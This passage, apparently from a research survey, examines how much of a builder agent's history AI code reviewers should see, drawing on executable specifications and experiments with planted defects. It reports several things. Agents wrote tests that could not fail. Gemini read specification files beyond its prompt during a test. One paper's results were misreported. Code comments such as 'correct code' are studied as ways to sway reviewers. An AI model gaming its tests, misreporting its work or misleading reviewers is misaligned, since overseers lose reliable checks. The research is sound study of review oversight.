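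The tools within these counts differ widely in what they show reviewers. The one that uses the discussion, cc-sdd, also lets its design reviewer read requirements and code, while Cross-Context Review is at the other extreme. Google's Elephant-Goldfish plugin can give most of its reviewers a list of other files to read, but withholds it from the reader who tests whether the document is understandable. Superpowers, a collection of instructions for coding agents, has the builder prepare the reviewer's context but never pass on the session's history. According to Superpowers' *Requesting Code Review*, this keeps the reviewer focused on the product and not on the builder's thought process. The builder still decides what the reviewer needs to know, so the prepared context will probably omit any decision the builder has forgotten.

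### Where the case for isolation still holds

Defenders of isolation can reply that an important decision belongs in the specification, and that a reviewer who knows the conversation might fill in a missing decision without realising it. This idea underlies the Elephant-Goldfish Model in Rensin's *Elephants, Goldfish and the New Golden Age of Software Engineering* (2026). An "elephant" drafts a design with a person over a long conversation, and a "goldfish" with no memory of it explains what the design means. If the goldfish has to guess, a programmer working from the same document will have to guess as well.

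That is a good reason to have at least one reader without the history. But such a reader will notice a missing decision only when its absence leaves the document unclear. The five-minute timeout would pass review, because both that reader and the programmer would understand it.

A second reply is that knowing the reasons makes reviewers less critical. One reviewer in *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) said of agreeing on solutions beforehand, "I don't need to challenge so much." The reviewer meant this as an advantage, and it does save time when the solution is right, but if the solution is wrong, the reviewer has already accepted it. Nous Research's *Pre-Commit Code Verification* states the opposing principle: "Fresh context finds what you miss." This objection applies most to full transcripts and defences, and less to a bare list of what the customer agreed.

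The third reply is that additional material distracts the model. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on pull requests that human engineers had already reviewed. All eight did worse as the prompt grew from the changed lines and a summary to include surrounding code and then information about tests. Kumar attributes this to how models spread their attention over long inputs, but the prompts grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so the kind of material probably mattered more than its length. None of the additions was a record of decisions, and the best-performing prompt included a summary of the change. The result supports selecting context carefully, but it is weak evidence about whether to include agreed decisions.

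Models also overlook things for reasons other than missing context. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) gave ChatGPT the files involved in each pull request and as many imported files as would fit. Its suggestions still overlapped little with those of human reviewers, and the study could not attribute the low overlap to a lack of context.

The hardest problem with a decision record is choosing who writes it. A builder that dropped the 60-second limit from the design may drop it from the record for the same reason, leaving the reviewer with no discrepancy to notice. Saving decisions as they happen, or having a separate agent extract them from the conversation, reduces this risk, although an extractor can also miss a decision or keep one that the customer later changed. In Farrag's experiment, giving the reviewer a full scripted conversation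 greatly helped it catch dropped decisions. Farrag notes that it is still unknown whether a shorter record would preserve that benefit.

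## The case for executable specifications over more reviewers

Some developers think that many reviewing models have nothing to check the code against, and that the argument over what to show a reviewer overlooks this bigger problem. Zietsman (2026), an independent software engineer, wants teams to write specifications that a computer can run against the code, and to use reviewing models only for what those specifications can't check.

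### Comparing code with code

If a builder's code and tests both set the pump's limit at 60 bar instead of 50, a reviewer who receives only the code and tests cannot tell that the limit is wrong.

Zietsman argues that a second reviewer from the same model family adds little, because similarly trained models tend to make the same mistakes. A model from another company may notice more, but it still lacks a statement of what the customer wanted. A specification provides that statement, which Zietsman says eliminates the circularity of reviewing code without one.

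Finally, the specification should be executable, because an automated test normally gives the same result every time, whereas a model can reach different verdicts on the same code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) asked four Claude models for security verdicts ten times on each of 26 prompts. On average, about 81% of the runs agreed with the most common verdict.

Most of this argument supports giving the reviewer a specification of any kind. That part counts against artifact-only review, such as Cognition's, but not against specification-only review. Only the last step favours an executable specification over one that a model reads.

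### Scenarios that run

Zietsman recommends behaviour-driven development (BDD). As *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, developers, testers and business staff first agree on concrete examples of what the software should do. They then write the examples as scenarios in a structured language called Gherkin and automate them. Each scenario gives a starting situation, an event and a required result:

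> Given the pump is running and the pressure is steady at 45 bar
> When the pressure jumps to 55 bar
> Then the pump stops within one second

A short piece of code behind each line sets up the situation, simulates the event or checks the result. The team runs the scenarios whenever the code changes, and a failure blocks the change. A controller that averages its readings over ten seconds would fail this scenario, because the average takes about five seconds to reach 50 bar. The scenario would also fail if an agent later removed the shut-off check while tidying the code, a risk Zietsman stresses.

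But some of the benefit comes before anything runs. The original requirement didn't say how quickly the pump must stop, so someone had to decide that to write the scenario. A model that read "within one second" without running anything would also have a good chance of noticing that the averaging was too slow.

### Three small experiments

Zietsman tested the argument on three sets of five Python functions, with one planted bug in each function. Models reviewed every function five times without a specification. Separately, Zietsman ran scenarios written to cover the same functions.

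The first set contained textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages and a leap-year function that mishandled century years. Claude and the scenarios both caught all five bugs in every run. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, because a model from the same family as the code's author found the bugs without a specification. Zietsman therefore narrowed the claim to bugs that count as errors only under the conventions of a particular field.

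The second set contained bugs of that kind. Zietsman discarded a first run because the functions' docstrings revealed the conventions. In the second run, Claude found three of the bugs every time: an insurance calculation that assumed every year has 365 days, a flat tax where the rate should rise with income, and an aircraft maintenance check triggered only when both limits were reached, though either should have been enough. It found a mistake in calculating shareholders' dilution in four out of five trials. It never noticed that a function for estimating interest rates used straight-line interpolation where the market convention is log-linear. It raised a concern about whether the data was sorted and declared the code correct.

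Zietsman thinks the three bugs that Claude always found were partly visible in the code. A hard-coded 365, for example, looks suspicious to any programmer. So the experiment mostly shows that detection depends on whether the code or the model's training contains a clue.

For the third set, Zietsman used four reviewers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, which was based on an older Claude model. The table shows how many of five runs found each bug.

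| Bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary for the "gas day" used in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Medical code for an external cause allowed as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong check digit in ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong electricity cost | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

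The scenarios again caught all five. No model noticed the medical coding error in any of its runs. The fuel reserve rule is 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft. The bug swapped these figures, and Claude asserted in all five runs that the swapped figures were the official ones.

In the fuel example, only Gemini applied the right rule and caught the bug, so adding it to a team that used only Claude would have helped. But if the four models had voted, the three that missed the bug would have outvoted Gemini. Repeating the review with Claude would not have helped either, because Claude applied the wrong standard and gave the same wrong answer every time.

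Amazon Q found the gas-day bug in all five runs until Zietsman removed an unused import that hinted at it. In its first run, Gemini read the specification files from disk, so Zietsman repeated the test in a sandbox. A team that wants to withhold material from a reviewer has to keep it out of the files the reviewer can read as well as out of the prompt.

### What the perfect score is worth

The scenarios caught all 15 bugs, which was almost guaranteed because Zietsman wrote them to target known bugs. Zietsman acknowledges that this gave them an unfair advantage. In ordinary work, nobody knows in advance where the bug is, and someone who doesn't know that external-cause codes can't be the main diagnosis won't write a scenario about it. The experiments compare a model without the relevant rule to a test that contains it, so they show that the rule matters.

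Zietsman did not give the models the same scenarios as text, so the experiments do not show that executing the scenarios matters. If the models had found the medical coding error from the text, executing the scenario would have added little in that case. Five functions per experiment are also too few to estimate how often either method works on real code.

All the reviewers in these tests are now outdated models, and newer ones may know more of the conventions. An agent with web access could also have looked up the published medical coding rule. Neither a newer model nor web access would help with an unpublished company policy. Zietsman considers this the most important case and thinks no public experiment can test it.

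Evidence from tests not aimed at known bugs is less favourable. The SWE-Bench benchmark has models fix real software issues and checks each fix with the project's own tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes how such tests can miss parts of the changed code or accept behaviour that only looks right. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests. If those rejections were correct, nearly a fifth of the accepted fixes were faulty.

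Executable checks can also reject good work. Before that evaluation, the researchers who strengthened the tests inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 where the new tests required details of one particular solution, and revised or removed those tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for the same fault in existing benchmarks and flags tasks where some reasonable fix would fail. Of the 2,434 failing fixes on flagged tasks, 90% failed only the tests of the requested change, compared with 51% of the 812 on unflagged tasks. Some of those fixes may have been wrong, but a test that wrongly rejects a correct fix will do so every time it runs.

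### Review against written rules in industry

In *SGCR*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested an AI code reviewer that uses written rules at HiThink Research, a Chinese company. Experienced developers wrote 140 rules for Java code, covering coding standards, security, performance and business logic. One part of the system gives the code and the rules to several copies of a model, and another model merges their findings. A separate part has a model look for problems without the rules, then retrieves any relevant rules to check the problems it reports.

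In a trial with 200 participants on a live project, developers adopted 117 of the system's 279 suggestions (42%), compared with 55 of 248 (22%) from the same model without the rules. The adoption rate was 37% with only the part that reads the rules first and 29% with only the part that searches freely. Wang and colleagues added the free search because they worried that a model given rules at the start might treat them as a checklist and overlook other problems.

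This is good evidence that rules make developers more likely to accept a reviewer's comments. As Zietsman also notes, it doesn't show that the reviewer finds more defects. Adoption is closer to precision than to recall, and a developer may adopt a suggestion about style while a serious bug goes unmentioned. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely precision and recall can differ. It tested reviewers on 174 pull requests, each with a known defect. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. The best systems found about a third of the defects.

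In the trial, models read the rules and judged the code, so it is also not evidence for executable specifications. Its rules applied to the whole codebase, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a reviewer can tell if one new feature meets its requirements.

Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026), in *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, came closer to that at the carmaker NIO. One agent turned requirements into precise rules, and another checked the code against those rules without running it. In mature WiFi software that had already passed its tests, the second agent reported eight possible violations. One was a high-priority bug, which the developers fixed. The researchers found no false alarms among the findings they inspected, but did not measure how many violations the agents missed.

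Reading code can be better than running it for some requirements. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a rule that generated passwords must have no identifiable pattern. If the code always puts a letter first and a digit second, a reader can see this, while a test might need to generate many passwords to reveal it.

### When models write the specification too

Zietsman argues that models have made scenarios quick to write, though teams have often considered them too time-consuming to write for everything. In a BMW study that Zietsman cites, practitioners reported that generating scenarios often saved a developer a full day per feature. People then only have to check that the scenarios match what they meant.

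That check keeps the specification independent when the builder also writes the scenarios. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a small trial in which agents wrote their tests before their code. Some tests still checked the program's output against itself, so they couldn't fail. The tests also weren't clearly better at catching deliberately introduced faults.

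Rules can also change when models write them down. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) studied a system that turns developers' past review comments into rules for later reviews. Of the 56 clauses they examined that the reviewer had relied on, only 2 were explicit in the original discussion, 38 added conditions to something a person had said, and 16 had no source the researchers could find. The additions may be sensible, but a reviewer that enforces them is partly enforcing requirements that a model introduced.

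In a later post, *Wardley Was Right*, Zietsman admits to having no complete answer to what should happen when agents write both the code and the specifications.

### What is left for model review

Zietsman divides the defects that escape executable specifications into five kinds. The examples here apply them to the pump.

| Why the scenarios miss it | Pump example | Zietsman's remedy |
|---|---|---|
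| Nobody has written the scenario | The pressure sensor fails | A more thorough specification |
| Covering every case costs too much | Thousands of combinations of pressure, temperature and valve settings | Automatically generated inputs, and perhaps a differently trained reviewer |
| It depends on the running system | An overloaded network delays the stop command | Load tests and monitoring |
| It concerns the code's structure | The display code bypasses the module that should read the sensor | Automatic rules, then model review for anything nobody wrote down |
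| The specification is wrong | The tank can withstand only 40 bar | User testing and other human feedback |

Zietsman would therefore use model review mainly to find structural problems, such as a half-finished move to a new design or code left over from an abandoned feature. A person decides whether to act on the model's advice or turn it into an automatic rule. Zietsman concedes that this is the least tested part of the scheme.

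It is also hard to reconcile with the original argument, since it assigns models to find the defects that no written standard covers. The surrounding code can partly substitute for a standard. If nine modules follow one pattern and the tenth doesn't, the reviewer can compare the tenth with the others. But the tenth may be a deliberate exception, and the reviewer would need a record of that decision to recognize it.

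The limits on model review look too narrow in other ways. Claude found every textbook bug without a scenario, so a model can catch some defects that nobody thought to specify. Models can also find faults in the specification itself. At NIO, the first agent reported 75 issues in 222 requirement items, including a password policy whose example broke the policy, which nobody had noticed for more than a year.

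Some teams already divide the work roughly as Zietsman suggests. Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*. Several had extended their automatic checks and left questions of architecture and context to people. One said, "If a rule is relevant, it must be enforced through linting," meaning by a program that checks code automatically. That practitioner was Strässle, the paper's co-author, so the quote is weak evidence of how common the view is.

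Scale is a harder problem. After an exchange with the strategist Simon Wardley, Zietsman accepted that scenarios work within one service or team but become unmanageable across a very large system, because the number of interactions grows too quickly. Ten features that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations. Zietsman now adds tests of the agreements between services, automatic limits on properties such as response time, and monitoring after release. Zietsman (2026) also accepted an objection from the software tester James Bach, that failing to detect a problem doesn't measure its absence. A team whose scenarios all pass knows that the software handles those examples, but must still judge how much the examples leave out.

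## What reviewers catch with and without the development history

The development history could mislead a reviewer by making a mistake look reasonable, or help by revealing a decision that the specification leaves out. Two controlled experiments from 2026 varied what a reviewing model could see and counted how many planted defects it found. One found no clear benefit from hiding the history. The other found a large benefit from showing a conversation, but only for defects that depended on something said in it.

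### Four ways to review the same work

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each artifact, 150 in all. For example, an altered function for counting business days skipped Sundays but counted Saturdays. The same model reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions.

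The table shows precision, recall and F1, the score that combines them. Song calculated F1 for each review before averaging, so the average F1 differs slightly from what the usual formula gives for the average precision and recall.

| Condition | What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact-only review | The artifact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2%, 25.0%, 23.7% |
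| Same-session review | The whole conversation and the artifact | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7%, 28.6%, third run excluded |
| Specification-only review | The original request and the artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8%, 20.8%, 26.9% |
| Second pass in the same session | The conversation, the artifact and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7%, 22.5%, 23.9% |

The scores are low partly because of how Song counted. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by line number, keywords and error type, so a real flaw that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm. Song notes in the later study of models from different companies that the program could also credit a finding that pointed to the right line but described a different problem.

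The first version of *Cross-Context Review* claimed that artifact-only review beat the other three conditions and that the ranking held in every run. Song later rechecked the records and found that artifact-only review beat the others only in the first run. Song also found that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so they may not have been the model's real output.

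Song excluded that run, which had the lowest score of the three same-session runs (19.4%). Including it would make artifact-only review significantly better than all three alternatives. With the run excluded, artifact-only review has a statistically significant advantage over a second pass in the same session (p = 0.004), but not over specification-only review (p = 0.057) or a single same-session review (p = 0.26).

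Even the surviving result may not be due to the history. For the second pass, Song specified a prompt with an instruction to concentrate on parts the model did not mention before. A model that follows this instruction may leave out errors it has already reported and add weaker complaints, which would lower its score even if the conversation did no harm. Song's records do not show which prompts the sessions actually received. Still, the result suggests that anyone who wants a second review should probably start a new session for it.

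### Where specification-only review came

The top score isn't evidence for specification-only review, because that reviewer didn't have the specification either. The condition closest to specification-only review came third and scored below same-session review in both runs that allow a comparison.

That comparison matters most here because both reviewers had the same request and artifact, and only one had the history. The 3.3-point gap favours showing the history, but Song did not test whether it could be due to chance. The program compared keywords with an answer key in Korean, and Song reports that the specification-only and artifact-only reviewers wrote in English, so they may have lost some matches. The later study instead reports that in the first run, 20 of the 30 artifact-only reviews were in English and most reviews in the other conditions were in Korean, so it is unclear how much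 writing in English lowered the scores.

It may seem odd that a reviewer with the request did worse than one without it. The difference may be chance, and in the later study withholding the request raised the scores of two weaker outside models but not those of the strongest. The kinds of error Song planted offer another explanation:

| Type of planted error | Artifact only | Same session | Request and artifact | Second pass |
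|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact or number | 48% | 50% | 41% | 40% |
| Internal contradiction | 37% | 35% | 31% | 31% |
| Problem in the intended environment | 13% | 18% | 9% | 16% |
| Something a reader could misunderstand | 19% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| Important omission | 19% | 20% | 13% | 14% |

None of these types is defined as a departure from the request. A reviewer can see that a business-day function counts Saturdays without knowing exactly what the user asked for. The reviewer therefore had little need for the request, and seeing it may have led the reviewer to check whether the work looked like what the user wanted. An experiment with errors such as a missing feature or a wrong limit would be a fairer test of specification-only review.

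Also, according to Song's logs, the same model planted the errors on instruction in separate sessions, rather than making them while doing the work. The conversation that produced the business-day function therefore presumably contains no argument for counting Saturdays that could have swayed the same-session reviewer. If a builder's reasoning does mislead reviewers, this experiment was unlikely to detect it.

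Song also had fresh sessions review the paper itself. One found 15 errors, including contradictions between the abstract and the results. Another then found that 7 of the 15 references had wrong or invented author names. But both sessions appear to have missed the false claim about the ranking, which Song found only by going back to the records. A reviewer who sees only the finished text can check its numbers against each other but not against the data.

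### Google's Elephant-Goldfish Model

The other experiment tests a method that programmers already use, the Elephant-Goldfish Model from Rensin's *Elephants, Goldfish and the New Golden Age of Software Engineering*. The programmer asks for code only when the "goldfish", which has no memory of the long "elephant" session, can understand the plan from the document alone.

Google turned the method into a plugin for coding agents, which thousands of its employees use every day, according to *Introducing the Elephant-Goldfish Model plugin* (2026). In the elephant session, the model interviews the developer, debates the choices, and drafts a document covering the problem, the technical plan, the alternatives and the files to change. The session produces no code.

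Google's announcement describes three kinds of goldfish review:

- In the comprehension check, a goldfish explains the design back to the elephant. If it gets the design wrong, the document needs more work.
- In the antagonistic review, several goldfish look for unusual cases, hidden dependencies and gaps in the logic.
- In the readiness check, a last goldfish decides whether the document contains everything a programmer needs, such as file paths, data structures and function signatures.

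Google describes the goldfish as objective critics because they share no "blind spots" with the designer. They don't share assumptions that arose in the conversation, but they do share any weaknesses of the model that both sessions use.

The plugin's website, Google's *Elephant-Goldfish Model*, gives a simple example of what a goldfish can catch. A plan for a student study space includes the line "We keep the Friday rule." A reader who missed the discussion will ask what that rule is. The same reader would have no reason to ask about the plan's opening date, even if it were wrong.

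### Three kinds of defect in one document

Farrag built an experiment around this difference. The chat-command design described earlier contained all three kinds of defect that Farrag planted:

- An omitted decision, in this case the one to turn off disk writes during tests.
- A conflict with an unwritten agreement, in this case the five-minute timeout that should have been 60 seconds.
- A defect visible in the document, in this case a claim to produce ten events when the design lists twelve.

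The wrong timeout would probably pass every step of Google's review. In the comprehension check, the goldfish would correctly explain that commands expire after five minutes. An antagonistic reviewer might wonder whether five minutes is too long, but would have no reason to prefer 60 seconds. The value would pass the readiness check because it is clear and complete. A programmer would build the five-minute timeout, and tests based on the document would confirm that it worked. A reviewer with the conversation would only have to find the developer's message and compare its timeout with the one in the document.

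Farrag used 47 public design documents from 31 software projects, including 11 from the plugin's own repository. A model planted three defects of each kind in every document. Another model session generated a conversation of about 2,000 words between a developer and an assistant. Each missing decision and each violated agreement appeared in it once. The conversation also included seven or eight agreements that the document followed, so the reviewer couldn't assume that everything in the conversation pointed to a defect.

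The main comparison used the same Claude Opus model and review instructions in fresh sessions. One reviewer had the document and the conversation, which the prompt presented as the reviewer's own earlier exchange, and the other had only the document. Each reviewed every document three times.

Three models from different companies judged whether each report identified the planted defects. To test the judges, Farrag inserted findings that were known to match and asked about defects that did not exist. In the main conditions, the judges recognised 3,362 of the 3,384 known matches and wrongly credited reports with finding 26 of the 2,256 nonexistent defects. The judges did well on these tests, but Farrag did not have people independently label the reviewers' ordinary findings.

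| Reviewer | Omitted decisions | Conflicts with unwritten agreements | Defects visible in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with the conversation | 94.8% | 98.3% | 87.5% |
| One reviewer with only the document | 62.4% | 0.2% | 88.4% |
| Google's plugin with only the document | 53.9% | 1.4% | 79.4% |

The 0.2% is a check that the experiment worked. Before the main reviews, Farrag tested the planted conflicts on models that had only the document and discarded any the models noticed. The remaining conflicts were therefore ones that a reviewer with only the document would almost always miss. The 98.3% is slightly more informative because the reviewer had to find each agreement and compare it with the document, but each agreement was explicit and easy to check.

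The result for omitted decisions is more informative because Farrag did not filter them in this way. Many, like the one about disk writes, left clues in the document, but access to the conversation still raised detection by about 32 percentage points. Detection rose on 36 documents, did not change on ten and fell on one.

Repeating the document-only review was a poor substitute for giving the reviewer the conversation, because another attempt didn't supply the missing information. Farrag looked at 140 cases in which two document-only reviews had missed an omission. The third document-only review found the omission in 11 of these cases, while a reviewer with the conversation found it in 121.

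### Did the conversation do any harm?

The two reviewers did almost equally well on defects visible in the document. Farrag had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 15 points as unimportant, and the data support a tighter limit of about 4.5 points. Telling the reviewer that the conversation was its own did not noticeably stop it from criticising the design.

Lengthening the history did little harm either. When Farrag expanded the conversation to about 10,000 words for 15 of the documents, the reviewer still found 92% of the omitted decisions, 99% of the conflicts and 90% of the visible defects. This is some evidence that reviewers won't miss important details in a long history, though an agent that has worked for hours may produce far more than 10,000 words.

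The scripted conversations were tidier than real ones, in which people change their minds and a decision may appear only in the output of a command. A reviewer who finds an abandoned decision in the transcript might reject a correct design, and this experiment didn't measure how often that happens. The conversations were also written to contain the right decisions rather than defend wrong ones, so this experiment, like Song's study, provides little evidence about a reviewer who reads a builder's persuasive case for a mistake.

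Natural defects may also be much harder to find. Farrag tested 11 older documents, each with one defect that the developers had later corrected. The reviewer with a conversation found three and the reviewer without one found four. These conversations contained nothing that wasn't already in the document, so they couldn't have provided the missing information. Both results are far below the 87% or 88% for planted defects visible in the document. Eleven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the main percentages are better for comparing reviewers than for predicting how many real defects a reviewer will find.

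### Five review stages against one

Farrag also tested whether Google's plugin found more than a single fresh reviewer did. The tested version had five stages: a general review, the comprehension check, a technical critique, another general review, and the readiness check. It then merged the findings into one report.

Across all three kinds of defect, the plugin found 44.9% and the single reviewer found 50.4%. Adjusting for the judges' errors made the gap 7.8 points. Under an earlier version of the judging instructions, the gap was 3.9 points, which could be due to chance. The plugin took about nine minutes per document, and the single reviewer took less than two.

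The single reviewer's instructions named the kinds of defect to look for, which gave it an advantage. When Farrag later removed that list, the reviewer still found 62.9% of the omitted decisions and 84.4% of the visible defects, and it remained at least as good as the plugin.

Running the single reviewer three times and combining the reports raised its recall to 54.4% and still took less time than the plugin. The developer would have about 69 findings to read, including duplicates, compared with 21 from the plugin. The three reviews together found 51 defects that the plugin missed, and the plugin found 11 that all three reviews missed, nine of which were omitted decisions.

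Merging the reports may cause some of the plugin's losses. When Farrag counted the findings from every stage as well as those in the final report, recall rose to 52.0%. The longer list also gave the judges more chances to credit a finding by mistake, so the loss from merging is probably smaller than this rise suggests.

This is a fair test of the plugin as an automatic defect finder, but not of everything it does. The reviewers had no access to the project's code, and no person answered their questions or revised the design. The comprehension check can also be useful when it finds no planted defect, because it shows the developer how a new reader understands the document.

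### Reviewers of agents' code

There appears to be no experiment designed to answer the central question by giving code reviewers the same specification and code, with and without the development history, and changing nothing else. Song's comparison included code, but the sessions may also have differed in language. Farrag's reviewers read designs rather than code. Two other studies from late 2026 come close in different ways.

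*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines 339 programs that agents wrote for 113 tasks, together with full records of the agents' work. A model compared each program with a hidden reference solution and wrote comments on the program's faults. These 882 comments were the standard for what a reviewer should find. A similar procedure, tried on changes that people had reviewed, recovered 81% of the human comments.

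A reviewer that saw only the changed code and the repository found 23.0% of the faults. Access to the full history raised this to 25.9%, though reviewers opened only about 10% of the history's text. Showing reviewers only the messages between user and agent, without the commands and their output, raised it to 29.0%. Giving them a structured list of questions, each linked to an event in the history, raised it to 30.4%.

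Across all six combinations of coding model and review tool, reviewers made 1,945 comments without the history and 1,890 with the messages. The difference in what they caught therefore does not simply reflect how much they commented. However, Luo and colleagues did not measure precision, so we don't know how many of the other comments were false alarms.

The builder's account can help a sceptical reviewer decide what to test, even when the account is wrong. In one case, an agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. Developers can register their own conversion functions, and the agent wrote that its new code would still use them. The reviewer checked this by registering a function that always returned 999. The new code returned 1, so it was ignoring the function.

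The weakness of this study is that the reviewer without the history also lacked the specification, which was the user's request at the start of the history. A reviewer given only that request might have achieved much of the same improvement. Nearly all the questions in the structured lists referred to later events as well as the request, which suggests that the reviewers used the rest of the history but doesn't show that they needed it.

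The benefits also varied by model. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed code from the same model, access to the full history slightly reduced recall with both review tools. The losses were two faults with one tool and one with the other, out of 185. They could easily be chance, so they are weak evidence that a model is too easily convinced by its own reasoning.

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) let reviewers see the specification. They gave reviewers a description of a software problem and an agent's proposed fix, and asked whether to accept the fix. In another condition, the reviewers received the full record of the agent's work. The initial set had 32 fixes to the Django web framework, nine of which left out required behaviour.

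Reviewers performed poorly both with and without the development history. Given only the problem and the fix, the smallest reviewer, Llama 8B, accepted all nine incomplete fixes, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of the faulty ones. Given the full history, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 17% of omissions. For each of the six reviewers, another input the researchers tried gave a better balance between catching defects and avoiding false rejections than the full history did.

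One fix was meant to make Django reject any value other than true or false in a certain database query. The agent's code checked whether the value was in a list containing True and False, but Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the code still accepted 1. A reviewer with the whole record was uncertain about the fix. The agent had overlooked the problem, so its account of the work was unlikely to mention it.

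Results from the project's official tests helped much more. With them, five of the six reviewers caught more defects and made fewer false rejections on another 122 fixes. This is expected because the same tests defined which fixes were correct. The reviewers were also small or old models, and current ones might do better with either the fix alone or the full record. Guo and colleagues therefore provide some evidence that the history isn't enough to reveal an omission, but little evidence of how much it would help or harm a strong reviewer today.

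There is also some direct evidence that a builder's reasoning can mislead. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that models trained to judge an agent's work without running the code relied more on features such as the agent's stated thoughts than on the final code change. In one case, a model focused on those thoughts and approved an incorrect fix. These models had learned to predict success from full records, so they may have picked up a shortcut that a reviewer told to look for bugs would avoid.

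### How the results fit together

The experiments disagree less once we separate defects by where the evidence for them lies. The pump controller can illustrate each kind:

| Where the evidence lies | Pump example | What the history adds |
|---|---|---|
| In the artifact | Two parts of the code use different units | Little or nothing, according to Song and Farrag |
| In the specification and the artifact | The pump keeps running above 50 bar | Unclear; Song's small difference favours the history, and Guo and colleagues' reviewers did poorly either way |
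| In the conversation, with a clue in the artifact | The design mentions a backup sensor but omits the agreed rule for switching to it | A large benefit in Farrag's experiment |
| Only in the conversation | The customer lowered the limit to 45 bar, but the specification still says 50 | The only way to find the defect |
| In the artifact, but the builder defended it | The builder argued convincingly for averaging the readings | Possible harm, as *R2E-Gym* suggests, but no controlled comparison |

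Song planted mostly visible defects, so it makes sense that no condition clearly beat a single same-session review. Farrag found the same thing for visible defects, and a large difference only where the conversation contained missing requirements. This supports giving a reviewer the customer's decisions, but it doesn't show that the reviewer also needs the builder's reasoning, drafts and failed attempts. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that some of this material can give useful leads, but they can't separate its value from that of the original request.

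The last row matters most to the argument for isolation, but planted errors test it poorly because a researcher adds them to a correct program after development, so nobody argued for them. A better experiment would collect mistakes that agents made on their own, along with the sessions in which they justified them, and give every reviewer the same complete specification. It would also need to include unusual but correct choices, because a builder's explanation might prevent false rejections as well as hide real defects.

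## How the author's account reaches a reviewer through the code itself

A reviewer in a fresh session doesn't see the builder's conversation, but the code usually contains much of the same account. An agent that has spent an hour deciding to average the pump's pressure readings will probably justify the decision in a comment, describe the averaging in a docstring, and write a test that checks for it. A specification-only reviewer still reads all three.

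| Where the account appears | Pump example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | "Averaging prevents false alarms" | Gives a reason to accept the averaging |
| Docstring | "Stops the pump when the ten-second average passes 50 bar" | Makes the averaging look like a requirement |
| Variable name | `true_pressure` for the averaged value | Hides the delay behind the sensor |
| Commit message | "Fix false shutdowns" | Presents the change as a repair |
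| Test | Expects the pump to stop within ten seconds of a jump to 55 bar | Turns the builder's reading into a passing result |

### When the docstring acts as the specification

Zietsman discarded the first run of one experiment with planted bugs because the docstrings stated the industry conventions that the code broke, so Claude could find the bugs by comparing each function with its docstring. Zietsman replaced the docstrings with neutral ones and concluded that a docstring containing the convention is a specification.

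Those docstrings were right, so comparing them with the code exposed the bugs. But if an author misunderstands a requirement and writes both the code and the docstring, the two will agree and the comparison won't reveal the bug.

One of Zietsman's functions, which calculates part of an insurance premium, can be adapted to show this. Suppose the specification requires the insurer to charge for the days of cover used, as a share of the actual number of days in the policy year. The agent writes:

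```python
def earned_premium(annual_premium, days_covered):
    """Return the premium for the days covered,
    based on the standard 365-day year."""
    return annual_premium * days_covered / 365
```

In a leap year, an annual premium of $732 comes to $2 a day, so 183 days should cost $366, but the function returns $367. A customer who keeps the policy for all 366 days pays $734.01, which is more than the annual premium.

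A reviewer with neither the specification nor the docstring sees an unexplained 365 and may well ask about leap years. In Zietsman's experiment, Claude caught a bug of this kind in all five runs once the docstring was neutral. The docstring above would explain the number. The code would then match its description, and the word "standard" suggests that insurers normally calculate premiums this way. A reviewer with nothing else to go on could reasonably approve it.

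Without the docstring, a reviewer with the specification would easily see that 365 conflicts with "the actual number of days". The docstring adds a second description of the intended behaviour, so the reviewer has to decide which to follow. The specification should take precedence, but the reviewer might read the docstring as an expert interpretation of the requirement, especially if the specification is vague. If it asked only for "a premium in proportion to the days covered", the docstring would be the reviewer's most precise statement of the rule.

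### Comments that change the verdict

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether such text affects reviewers who have the task description. They collected human-written solutions to beginner programming-contest problems, with 200 problems in each of five languages and one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. They removed the existing comments and then made six kinds of change, none of which affected what the programs did:

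- **Self-declared correctness:** the comment "correct code".
- **Claimed expertise:** a comment attributing the code to an expert.
- **Claimed inexperience:** a comment attributing it to a beginner.
- **Misleading task description:** two or three comments that misdescribe what the code does.
- **Renamed variables:** random 24-letter names.
- **Added complexity:** a function that the program never uses.

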